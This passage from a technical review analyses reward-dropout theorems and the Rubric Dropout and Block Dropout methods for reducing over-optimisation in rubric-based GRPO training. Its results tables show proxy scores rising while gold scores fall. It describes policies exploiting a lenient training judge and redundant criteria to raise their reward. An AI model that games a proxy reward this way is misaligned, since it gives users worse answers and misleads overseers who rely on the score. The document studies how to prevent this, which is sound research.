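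A charitable reader could also suppose that the preprint measures rewards after subtracting $\ln Z$, which makes $Z$ equal to one. The upper bound then holds. But some rewards become negative, contrary to the preprint's assumption, so setting a reward to zero no longer gives it the lowest possible value.

The second theorem needs a further assumption, that the policy's entropy falls to zero at the optimum. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. In the two-text example, the best policy has an entropy of 0.675, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two texts. A second proof in the preprint drops the term $\ln\pi(\tau)$ as irrelevant to the relation between reward and likelihood, but $\ln\pi(\tau)$ varies from text to text just as they do. What the optimum implies is

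$$R(\tau)=\ln\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\beta(\tau)}+\ln Z,$$

so a text's reward determines how much more often the best policy writes it than the reference model does. It doesn't determine whether the text was probable to begin with.

Whether reward and likelihood conflict therefore depends on the task. If the rewards in the example were $(1,\,0)$ instead, the more probable text would also be the higher-reward one, and moving probability to it would raise both reward and likelihood.

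This reversed example is a problem for the Pareto framing. The best policy for $J$ is now about $(0.916,\,0.084)$, with expected reward 0.916 and expected likelihood 0.749. A policy that always writes the first text does better on both, scoring 1 and 0.8. In general, $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every text that the reference model can write. If one of these texts beats another on both reward and likelihood, shifting probability from the worse text to the better one improves both averages, so $\pi^*$ isn't Pareto efficient under Lee and Lim's definition. The KL objective also rewards variety, which neither expected reward nor expected likelihood measures.

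### Is a positive sum necessary, or enough?

The 2024 proof shows that a positive sum $R(\tau)+\ln\beta(\tau)$ is sufficient for a positive total reward, but the theorem is that a positive sum is necessary for Pareto improvement. This table gives a counterexample to the theorem with three texts and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
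| Likelihood $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward $R$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $R+\ln\beta$ | −0.49 | −0.60 | −1.51 |
| Policy before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The condition fails for all three texts, but moving a tenth of the probability from text 3 to text 2 still raises the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.35 and the expected likelihood from 0.38 to 0.39. The preprint's version of the condition, which averages over the policy, fails here too.

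The condition is also not sufficient for a Pareto improvement, although Lee and Lim write that both objectives can always improve while it holds. In the earlier example of two texts with $\beta=(0.8,\,0.2)$, adding 2 to both rewards gives $R=(2,\,3)$. The sums are now 1.78 and 1.39, so the condition holds for both texts. But the second text still has the higher reward and the lower likelihood, so any change that improves one average worsens the other.

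Adding the constant also leaves the expected gradient unchanged in ordinary training, where the policy generates its own training text. A constant $c$ adds $c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\ln\pi(\tau)]$ to that gradient, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one and so their changes cancel. Korbak and colleagues rely on the same fact when they subtract a baseline. A trainer could therefore satisfy the condition by choosing a different zero point for the reward scale, and the policy would learn the same thing on average.

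The preprint's rewards are at most 1, so a text meets the condition only if its likelihood exceeds $1/e\approx0.37$. At most two texts can be that probable, so in any realistic language the condition fails for some texts. The 26-token text from the earlier example would need a reward above 18 to meet it.

Lee and Lim may have avoided this problem in their experiments by averaging the probability over tokens. The 2024 paper defines its likelihood measure, which it labels "accuracy", as $\beta(\hat\tau)$ for a generated text $\hat\tau$. Its tables add this to the reward, and several sums exceed 1, up to 1.152. The probability of a whole text is normally close to zero, so the sums could hardly be this high if the classifier's output is at most 1. A per-token average could be much higher. If it were 0.5, its logarithm would be −0.69, and a reward of 0.7 would be enough to offset it. But a per-token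 average isn't a probability distribution over texts, so the derivation, which starts from the KL divergence between two such distributions, would no longer apply to the quantity in the experiments.

Quantile dropout also doesn't guarantee the theorem's condition, which requires a positive sum for every text, including the dropped ones. It only selects which texts count in the update, and because its threshold is relative to the batch, even the texts it keeps may have scores that aren't positive.

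A more basic problem is that the preprint's reasoning depends on a high average reward, and setting non-negative rewards to zero can only lower the average. In the earlier batch of ten texts, quantile dropout lowers it from 0.50 to 0.185. Lee and Lim argue that one very high reward does more to satisfy the condition than many middling ones, but the filter only removes the other rewards without adding any high ones.

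### What the update does

Leave the theorems aside and look at the update printed in the 2024 algorithm. Write $w(\tau)$ for a text's score after masking. The policy moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\beta}\big[w(\tau)\,\nabla\ln\pi(\tau)\big]=\nabla\sum_\tau\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,\ln\pi(\tau).$$

The sum on the right is a weighted log-likelihood. It is the objective of ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a set of texts, except that each text counts in proportion to its score. If no score is negative, the policy that maximises it is

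$$q(\tau)=\frac{\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\beta(\tau')\,w(\tau')}.$$

So the policy learns to write each text with the reference model's probability multiplied by the text's score. At the optimum of $J$, the multiplier is instead $e^{R(\tau)}$.

Random dropout multiplies the expected score of every text by the same factor, $1-\gamma$. This factor cancels in $q$, so dropout doesn't change where training ends up. This predicts the null result for random dropout without requiring Lee and Lim's condition.

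Quantile dropout does change where training ends up. The next table compares the possible end points for four texts. At a dropout rate of 0.7, the filter keeps texts 3 and 4, which together make up 30% of what the reference model writes.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average score | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
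| Optimum of $J$ | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| No dropout or random dropout | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quantile dropout | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

In this example, quantile dropout gets the most reward and loses the most likelihood. The example is unfavourable to it because the higher-reward texts are less probable. If the scores were in reverse order and the dropout rate were 0.3, the filter would keep the two most probable texts and raise the average likelihood from 0.30 to 0.36. The filter does not itself protect likelihood when it uses only the reward, as it did in 2023.

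The 2024 algorithm adds $\ln\beta(\tau)$ to the score before filtering, which gives likelihood some protection because an improbable text now needs a higher reward to pass the filter. How much higher depends on the scale of the log-likelihood, which the paper leaves unclear. The low sampling temperature of 0.4 also helps, since it changes the probabilities of two candidate words from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.73 and 0.27.

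The more general safeguard is that every text in the update comes from the reference model. If a filter keeps the best fifth of the samples and weights them equally, the target policy is the reference model restricted to its own best fifth. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln 5\approx1.6$ for a whole text, and at a dropout rate of 0.95 it is $\ln 20\approx3.0$. Uneven scores change these figures somewhat. For the four texts in the table, the divergence is 0.12 without dropout and 1.21 with quantile dropout. Sampling from the reference model therefore keeps the policy close to it, though the filter gives up some of that closeness for higher reward.

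These are the end points for a policy that can represent any distribution and is trained to convergence. A real network, trained for a few epochs on a limited set of openings, may not reach them or may memorise particular texts.

### Negative scores and missing importance weights

When some scores are negative, the weighted likelihood objective has no maximum. It contains a term such as $-0.4\ln\pi(\tau)$, which grows without limit as $\pi(\tau)$ approaches zero, so each update lowers the probability of the text $\tau$ further.

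Ordinary policy gradients have less of this problem, because a policy that rarely generates a text is rarely penalized for it. Here the reference model generates the text at the same rate whatever the policy has learned. A quantile filter can even make the worst texts more likely. If four texts score −17, −18, −19 and −20 and the filter sets the lower two scores to zero, probability moves from the two best texts to the two worst.

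The paper's derivation applies the importance weight and uses the total reward, including $-\ln\pi(\tau)$, but the printed algorithm has neither. The difference matters, because each version leads to a different policy:

- With the importance weight and the total reward, the update follows the gradient of $J$, and the destination is $\beta(\tau)e^{R(\tau)}/Z$.
- With the importance weight but without $-\ln\pi(\tau)$, the update climbs the expected score alone. The best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, text 4 in the table, and quantile dropout doesn't change this because that text keeps its score.
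- With neither, as in the printed algorithm, the destination is the weighted likelihood solution.

If Lee and Lim's clipping caps each weight at 1 and the score omits $-\ln\pi(\tau)$, the four texts end up with probabilities of about 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 without any dropout. The clipping itself acts as a mild filter, because texts with low scores lose probability and then weight, until their probability falls to about 0. Random dropout doesn't change where training ends up on average in any of these versions, so its null result doesn't indicate which version the experiments used.

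The preprint's algorithm uses $\nabla\pi(\tau)$ in place of $\nabla\ln\pi(\tau)$, so in effect it maximizes yet another objective, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\beta(\tau)R(\tau)]$. Likelihoods of whole texts differ by many orders of magnitude, while rewards lie between 0 and 1, so likelihood would dominate this product. That might explain the 2023 run in which reward eventually fell while likelihood kept rising. Lee and Lim take the same run as evidence for their upper bound. Without the code, it is hard to tell whether they trained with the printed formula.

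### A close relative: rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Quantile dropout, read as weighted likelihood, looks a lot like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, an established and simpler method. In that method, a model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the best ones with the ordinary supervised objective. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents this as using the scores to curate better training data. RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, belong to this family of methods, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) revisits it.

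Lee and Lim mention rejection sampling as related work, but say such methods don't account for the conflict between likelihood and reward. They also suggest combining rejection sampling with reward dropout in future work, though the two already overlap heavily. If every kept text had the same weight, quantile dropout on reward would be rejection sampling with one fixed set of samples. The remaining differences are the weighting by score and, in the 2024 version, the log-likelihood term.

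Another possible difference is which texts are ranked against each other. Some forms of rejection sampling keep the best answer to each prompt, so every prompt contributes something. Lee and Lim's filter ranks a whole batch, and the texts in a batch may have different openings. If the wanted topic is sport, an opening about a football club will lead to high scores much more easily than one about a central bank. The policy may then learn mostly from openings already close to the topic, and learn little about steering the others. Ranking the ten continuations of each opening against one another would avoid this, and the 2024 data would have allowed it.

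The fixed reference model also limits how far selection can go. A trainer could instead sample from the newly trained policy and filter again. Keeping the best fifth twice would leave the best 4% of the original model's texts and double the KL divergence from 1.6 to 3.2. Each round would increase the reward, but it would also produce more of whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly.

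## How are rubric criteria dropped without making answers incomparable?

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, draws one mask per prompt, not one per answer. At each training step, it scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

### One training step

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The training judge grades an answer on all of the rubric's criteria in a single call and returns a verdict $s_k$ of 0 or 1 for each.
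3. The algorithm removes a random share $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
4. The reward is the weighted share satisfied among the rest. If $S$ is the set of kept criteria and $W_S$ their total weight,

$$R_S=\frac{1}{W_S}\sum_{k\in S}w_k s_k.$$

5. GRPO turns the 16 rewards into group-relative advantages and updates the policy.

The algorithm rounds the number of criteria to drop, so the share dropped is only approximately $f$. The medical training rubrics have 8 to 67 criteria, about 30 on average. Even at $f=0.6$, the highest rate in the experiments, rounding alone leaves at least three criteria in each rubric.

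The trainer applies the mask after the judge has scored every criterion, so dropout neither adds nor saves judge calls and doesn't change any verdict. The trainer can still log the full-rubric reward at every step, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, send the judge a separate request for each criterion, or about 7,700 requests per step for 256 medical answers. In a setup like theirs, dropping criteria before judging at $f=0.5$ would roughly halve that number.

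Yang and colleagues give all 16 answers to a prompt the same mask by seeding the random draw with a hash of the prompt's identifier and the training step. Code that scores one answer at a time can then reproduce the mask for each answer. The same prompt gets a new mask when it comes up again, and two prompts in the same step get different ones.

The main comparisons cover only 600 steps, though, or about 1.3 passes through the data, so most prompts get a single mask. Redrawing the mask therefore matters mainly for criteria that recur across prompts, such as "uses clear language", which count for some prompts and not for others.

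### Four answers under three kinds of mask

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the policy writes four answers. The rubric, weights and verdicts here are invented.

| | Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the right dose | 5 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 2 | Lists the signs that need a doctor | 4 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 3 | Warns against doubling up on the same drug | 4 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
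| 4 | Explains what causes fever | 3 | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| 5 | Uses headings | 2 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | Uses plain language | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |

At $f=0.5$, each mask keeps three of the six criteria. The next table compares the full rubric, one shared mask, and a separate mask for each answer.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric: reward | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Full rubric: advantage | +1.54 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.23 |
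| Shared mask: criteria kept | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Shared mask: reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shared mask: advantage | +1.57 | −0.17 | −1.22 | −0.17 |
| Separate masks: criteria kept | 2, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Separate masks: reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Separate masks: advantage | −0.26 | +0.09 | −1.31 | +1.49 |

Under these separate masks, the update favours D, which gives no dose and no warnings, because D happened to be scored on exactly the criteria it meets. The update also makes A less probable, although A meets every criterion that D meets and two more. With a shared mask, D can never score higher than A, because any criterion that earns D points earns A the same points.

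Yang and colleagues write that comparing answers under separate masks would be meaningless, which is a little strong. Each answer has 20 possible masks, which makes 400 pairs, and A scores higher than D in 364 of them and lower in only 14. The bigger problem is noise between answers of similar quality. If the group contained two identical copies of D, separate masks would give them different rewards 85% of the time, and the policy would learn from a difference that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues list no runs with separate masks, so the size of this problem in training is unknown.

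A shared mask is noisy too. C is better than D under the full rubric, but the mask in the table reverses their order, as do five of the other 19. Real rubrics behave similarly. Yazdani and colleagues split rubrics into random halves, ranked the same answers by each half, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.27 on medical prompts and 0.22 on science prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Yang and colleagues also train on. The two halves share no criteria, so each agrees better with the full rubric than with the other half. Still, at $f=0.5$ the policy's reward is only a rough measure of how well an answer meets the full rubric.

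### Why the normaliser cancels

Masks differ in how much weight they keep. In the example, keeping criteria 1, 2 and 3 leaves a weight of 13, and keeping 4, 5 and 6 leaves 7. If all answers share the mask, it doesn't matter under GRPO whether the reward is divided by the kept weight, by the full weight of 20, or not divided.

Write $c_i=\sum_{k\in S}w_k s_{k,i}$ for the points that answer $i$ earns on the kept criteria, and let the reward be $c_i/Z$, where $Z$ is any positive number that depends only on the mask. Every answer in the group then has the same $Z$. Dividing all the points by $Z$ divides their mean and their standard deviation by $Z$ as well, so

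$$A_i=\frac{c_i/Z-\mathrm{mean}(c)/Z}{\mathrm{std}(c)/Z}=\frac{c_i-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}.$$

With separate masks, each answer would have its own $Z_i$, and the last step would fail.

The proof assumes that the answers in a group don't all get the same points. If they do, the standard deviation is zero and the group gives no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. A mask can silence a group by dropping every criterion on which the answers differ. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for all eight answers in a group. Dropping one of those criteria does not change the advantages. If only three of 30 criteria distinguish the answers, a mask that drops 15 at random removes all three in about 11% of draws. If twelve do, it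 almost never removes them all.

GRPO code also adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Yazdani and colleagues prove a more general cancellation, which also covers adding a constant to every reward, and state that it requires $\varepsilon=0$. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the denominator above becomes $\mathrm{std}(c)+\varepsilon Z$, a negligible change unless the answers are nearly tied.

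Some variants of GRPO remove the cancellation completely. Dr. GRPO, which Bay and Yearick analyse, does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantage is $(c_i-\mathrm{mean}(c))/Z$. In the example, dividing by the kept weight of 10 would produce updates twice as large as dividing by the full weight of 20. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean but takes the standard deviation over the whole batch. Its rewards come from a right-or-wrong checker, but if it were used with masked rubrics, prompts whose masks kept little weight would get larger updates than others. A trainer who uses either variant has to choose $Z$ deliberately.

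$Z$ must also be positive, but it might not be if a rubric gives negative points for mistakes. Yazdani and colleagues prevent this by replacing each penalty with positive points for avoiding the mistake.

### When several criteria make the same demand

Dropping one criterion achieves little if another asks for the same thing in different words. Suppose $r$ criteria always get identical verdicts. If the algorithm drops each one independently with probability $f$, the demand disappears only when all of them do, with probability $f^r$. Block Dropout, the second method from Yang and colleagues, puts the copies into one block and keeps or drops them together, so the demand disappears with probability $f$. For three copies and $f=0.5$:

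| Copies that still count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent masking | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Block masking | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The algorithm actually drops a fixed number $d$ of the $K$ criteria, which changes the first probability to

$$\binom{K-r}{d-r}\Big/\binom{K}{d}.$$

For three copies in a rubric of 30, that is 11.2%. In a rubric of six, it is only 5%.

On average, 1.5 copies count in both rows of the table, so block masking doesn't stop a repeated demand from counting three times as much as a single one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) identifies this repeated credit as a way for a worse answer to get the higher score. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to filter out redundant criteria, then lowers the weights of those whose verdicts are correlated. Under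 its weighting formula, two near-copies together count about 1.4 times as much as one unrelated criterion, instead of twice as much. This raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

Similar criteria may also be worth keeping. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), language models in several roles write criteria for the same prompt, and the method removes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently write similar criteria, the shared requirement may be important, and a model that merges them may introduce its own bias. Block Dropout is consistent with this approach because it leaves every criterion and weight in place.

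### How the blocks are built

Yang and colleagues build the blocks once, before training, from the wording of the criteria. An embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each criterion into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They compare the lists using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions match. They link two criteria if their similarity is at least 0.62, and criteria connected by links, directly or through other criteria, form a block.

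If the first criterion resembles the second and the second resembles the third, all three share a block even if the first and third have little in common. To limit this, the procedure breaks up any block that contains more than three criteria and more than 40% of the rubric, and treats its members separately. This also removes protection from criteria that restate the same demand if there are too many of them. In a rubric of 16 criteria, six restatements stay in a block, but seven are treated separately.

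Yang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 by inspecting examples. At 0.60, blocks often contained criteria on the same broad topic but with different requirements. The researchers kept 0.62 throughout and didn't tune it on training results. This avoids picking a value that happened to work, but another value might work better.

During training, the algorithm visits the blocks in random order and drops them until it has removed a share $f$ of the rubric's weight, skipping any block whose removal would leave fewer than three criteria. Independent dropout counts criteria instead of weight, so the two methods differ slightly in how much they drop, as well as in which criteria they drop together.

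#### A rubric about a child's elbow

One of the published examples is a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The procedure sorts its 16 criteria into five blocks:

- Four criteria ask for the correct name of the condition, the usual age range of 1 to 4 years and the peak at 2 to 3. One of them requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each.
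- Three ask for the wider range of about six months to five or six years, or for the peak as an exact interval in its own sentence.
- Three ask for the upper age limit, one of them under a specific heading.
- Two ask for a brief answer that stays on the age range.
- Four ask for the anatomical reason, one of them for the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

The third block is a good example of redundancy because two of its criteria require nearly the same two facts. The first block is a less convincing example because naming the condition and giving its age range are different requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts criteria as redundant only if removing one would leave what is being evaluated essentially unchanged, and the pair in the first block doesn't meet that definition. The peak age also appears in both of the first two blocks,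 so if one block is dropped, the other still has a criterion that rewards it.

If all 16 criteria had equal weight, only 11 block masks would be possible at $f=0.5$, each dropping 8 to 11 criteria. Independent masking can drop eight criteria in 12,870 ways. Most prompts get only one or two masks in a run, so having fewer possible masks for a single prompt probably matters little.

#### Similar words, different verdicts

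Similar wording is only a weak sign that two criteria reward the same behaviour. Yazdani and colleagues looked for pairs of criteria whose verdicts agreed more than the overall quality of the answers could explain. Among the most similarly worded pairs, 24% in medicine and 20% in science did, but about 12% would have done so by chance. The study measured similarity by shared words, not embeddings, so it isn't a direct test of the blocks, but it suggests that many text-based blocks contain criteria that a policy satisfies separately.

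### Costs and untested variants

Rubric Dropout requires only one changed line in the reward function and one setting, $f$. Block Dropout also needs the clustering step and its similarity threshold. A less visible drawback is that each update loses information. When Yazdani and colleagues trained with GRPO on a random half of the criteria, the share of criteria satisfied on test prompts, averaged over four datasets, was 2.3 percentage points lower than with full rubrics. They did one run per condition. Yang and colleagues, in contrast, report almost no loss of full-rubric reward on their training prompts.

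Random masks treat all criteria alike, including those that protect users. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has an "Essential" category for critical facts and safety checks, without which an answer is invalid. A prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the few items about what to avoid, such as incorrect statements or unsafe instructions, as a rubric's only protection against padded and error-prone answers. When a mask drops such an item, an answer that violates it is not penalized for that at that step. If several of these items have similar wording, a block mask is more likely than an independent mask to drop them together. In the elbow rubric, again with equal weights, a block mask removes both criteria on brevity and focus in 57% of draws, compared with 23% for an independent mask that drops eight criteria.

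Yang and colleagues mention but did not test a separate dropout rate for each criterion, set to zero for criteria that must always count. This would also change the average reward. If a safety criterion holds 5 of a rubric's 20 points and the other criteria each count half the time, its average share of the points rises from 25% to 40%. The increase may be welcome, since the same prompt in *Eat Your Precision* treats the listed weights of such items as too low. But a criterion that counts at every step is a fixed target, so the trainer would want to use a zero rate only for criteria that the judge grades reliably.

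A second untested idea is to start with a high $f$ and lower it to zero during training. By the end, the policy would be trained on the complete rubric, but over-optimisation tends to appear late in training, when this schedule would have removed most of the protection against it.

The third is to build blocks during training from the verdicts on the current answers. This would catch criteria that are worded differently but reward the same trick, such as a standard closing paragraph that satisfies demands for both a summary and next steps. *MatrixReward* (2026) does something similar with weights, giving a criterion less weight when its scores on the current answers correlate with those of other criteria. But correlations from 16 answers are noisy, and they can't be computed for a criterion that all the answers pass or all fail. Two criteria can also correlate because good answers satisfy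 both, in which case a block would remove two useful demands together.

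## Does dropping rubric criteria reduce over-optimisation?

Dropping criteria probably reduces over-optimisation on science questions, although it only slows the decline in quality. On medical questions, the gains are small enough to be due to chance. All the direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained almost every configuration only once. In their science runs, keeping all the criteria and stopping at the right moment produced a much better model than dropping criteria and training to the end.

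### The setup

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and compared no dropout with dropout rates of about 30% and 50%. They trained each model separately on medical prompts and on science prompts from RubricHub.

The test prompts have their own rubrics, which share no criteria with the training rubrics. HealthBench-Hard contains 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, with about 12 criteria each. ResearchQA contains scholarly questions from 75 fields, with about seven criteria each. RubricHub's science set draws on ResearchQA, and 335 of the 703 validation prompts also occur in the training data, so the reported scores cover only the other 368. Yang and colleagues call both tests out-of-distribution, but the term fits HealthBench-Hard better because the ResearchQA test questions come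 from the same collection as the training questions.

Every 20 steps, two judges graded the policy's answers to the test prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score. It is a stronger model from another company and costs at least 20 times as much per token. The main comparison averages each run's scores over steps 400 to 600, which smooths out noise between checkpoints. This window comes after the gold score has peaked, so it favours any method that delays the decline.

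### The decline without dropout

In the 8B medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell much further in the science run, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600.

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues saw it too, using the same training judge, with HealthBench scores peaking at step 200. The two rubric studies aren't fully independent, since both come from Scale AI and share a co-author.

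### Results at three model sizes

In this table, "late gold" and "overclaim" are averages over steps 400 to 600, and "peak" is the best gold score at any checkpoint. All values are percentages.

| Model | Dropout | Medical peak | Medical late gold | Medical overclaim | Science peak | Science late gold | Science overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
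| | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4B | none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| | 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 45.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 | 40.3 |
| | 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 41.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B | none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
| | 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 36.8 | 45.4 |
| | 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 44.1 |

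The effect is largest for the 8B model in science, where a 50% dropout rate raises the gold score late in training by 7 points. In medicine, the 8B model gains about 2 points, and the 1.7B model gains nothing at 50%. The better rate varies with model size and domain. At 4B it is 50% in medicine and 30% in science, and at 1.7B it is the reverse.

Most of the decline remains with dropout. The 8B science policy falls 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. At step 600, the dropout run is about 7.4 points ahead, and 2.3 of those points come from its higher peak. In the 1.7B science run with 30% dropout, the higher peak accounts for the whole gain, because the late average is 16.8 points below the peak, compared with 15.9 points without dropout.

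Overclaim is lower in all twelve dropout runs, but this mostly repeats the evidence from the higher gold pass rates. The gold judge's pass rate equals the training judge's pass rate, minus overclaim, plus the few criteria that only the gold judge accepts. At step 600, the 8B medical runs had nearly the same pass rate under the training judge (87.7% without dropout and 87.1% with 50%), so their higher gold pass rate and lower overclaim are almost the same observation. For the 1.7B medical model, the gap between the two judges' scores even widened, from 50.0 points without dropout to 50.7 at 30% and 52.5 at 50%.

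Yang and colleagues also conclude that dropout doesn't harm performance on the training task, because the full-rubric training reward stays within about 1.5 points of the run without dropout. But that reward is the lenient judge's score, which is between 92% and 98% in every run. As *MetaRubric* (2026) notes, a judge that credits vague statements gives the same reward to an answer that does what a criterion requires and to one that omits it. A near-perfect score from such a judge can't show that the answers to training prompts stayed good.

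### How much do identical runs differ?

Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4B medical model at a dropout rate of 50%. The two runs with independent dropout had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. The first run's 3-point gain is the largest medical gain in the study and the source of the abstract's claim of an improvement of up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard. The repeat had no gain, and the average gain across the two runs is about 1.5 points.

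A similar experiment gives a better estimate of noise than one repeated pair. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using three random seeds per configuration. With an ordinary weighted-sum reward, the three runs scored 30.8, 33.0 and 31.8 on HealthBench (standard deviation 1.1) and 60.4, 64.6 and 63.6 on ResearchQA (standard deviation 2.2). The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 1.6 points on HealthBench and 3.1 on ResearchQA.

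Against these figures, the science gains of 5 to 7 points stand out, but those of 2 to 3 points don't. In medicine, only the gain of 3 points comes close, and that is the one that didn't repeat. The comparison is rough because those runs lasted 300 steps and had a different judge, and runs may drift further apart once the gold score starts to fall.

The pattern across the table is stronger evidence than any one row. Yang and colleagues stress that at least one dropout rate beats the baseline for every model and domain. That is a weak test, because even if dropout had no effect, the better of the two dropout runs would beat the baseline two times in three. A more demanding test is how often the baseline comes last of the three runs. It comes last in five of the six cases and ties for last in the sixth. If dropout had no effect, the baseline would come last in all six, counting the tie, about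 once in 700 tries. If the repeat run's 23.1 replaces the 26.2, the baseline is last in five cases, and it would come last in at least five about once in 56 tries by chance.

Running more seeds would be feasible at this scale. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on HealthBench rubrics and averaged all its results over five seeds.

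### Does Block Dropout add anything?

Block Dropout, which drops similarly worded criteria together, did better than independent dropout in every published comparison. The table gives the difference in points between the two methods, both at a dropout rate of about 50%.

| | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, gold score | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| Science, overclaim | −1.7 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
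| Medical, gold score | +0.8 | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| Medical, overclaim | −2.7 | −1.3 | −3.4 |

The largest gold gain, 2.8 points for the 4B medical model, depends on which runs are compared. Yang and colleagues ran both methods twice on this model and compared the later runs, which scored 25.9 with Block Dropout and 23.1 without it. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 25.1, which was 1.1 points below the 26.2 scored without it. Averaged over both runs of each method, the gain is 0.85 points.

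The main results give independent dropout a score of 26.2 in this setting, while the Block Dropout comparison uses 23.1. Each choice makes the method under discussion look better, although the appendix gives all four scores.

The remaining differences are about the size of the noise between runs. They are all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. If the earlier medical pair replaces the later one and one exception is allowed, the chance is about one in nine. Block Dropout also wasn't always the best way to improve on a 50% rate. In 4B science, it brought the late gold score to about 45.5, but independent dropout at 30% reached 47.0.

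Yang and colleagues also measured how much of a dropped criterion's signal is still present in the criteria that remain. They used the 8B science policies' saved answers to eight test prompts, 16 per prompt. For each dropped criterion, they found the kept criterion whose verdicts correlated most with its own. Among criteria on which the answers differed, this correlation averaged 0.41 under independent masks and 0.07 under block masks. However, they built these blocks from the verdicts, whereas the blocks used in training come from wording alone. The 0.07 is therefore a best case, and the correlation under the training blocks may be much higher.

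In the same measurement, dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between answers to the same prompt, because the kept criteria carried much of the same information as the dropped ones. The estimate for block masks is about 30%.

### Which criteria improve

For each main type of criterion, the table shows the share that the gold judge accepted at step 600. These shares give some idea of what dropout preserves.

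| Criterion type | 8B, none | 8B, 30% | 8B, 50% | 4B, none | 4B, 30% | 4B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: clinical | 50.2 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Medical: context-awareness | 31.3 | 33.8 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
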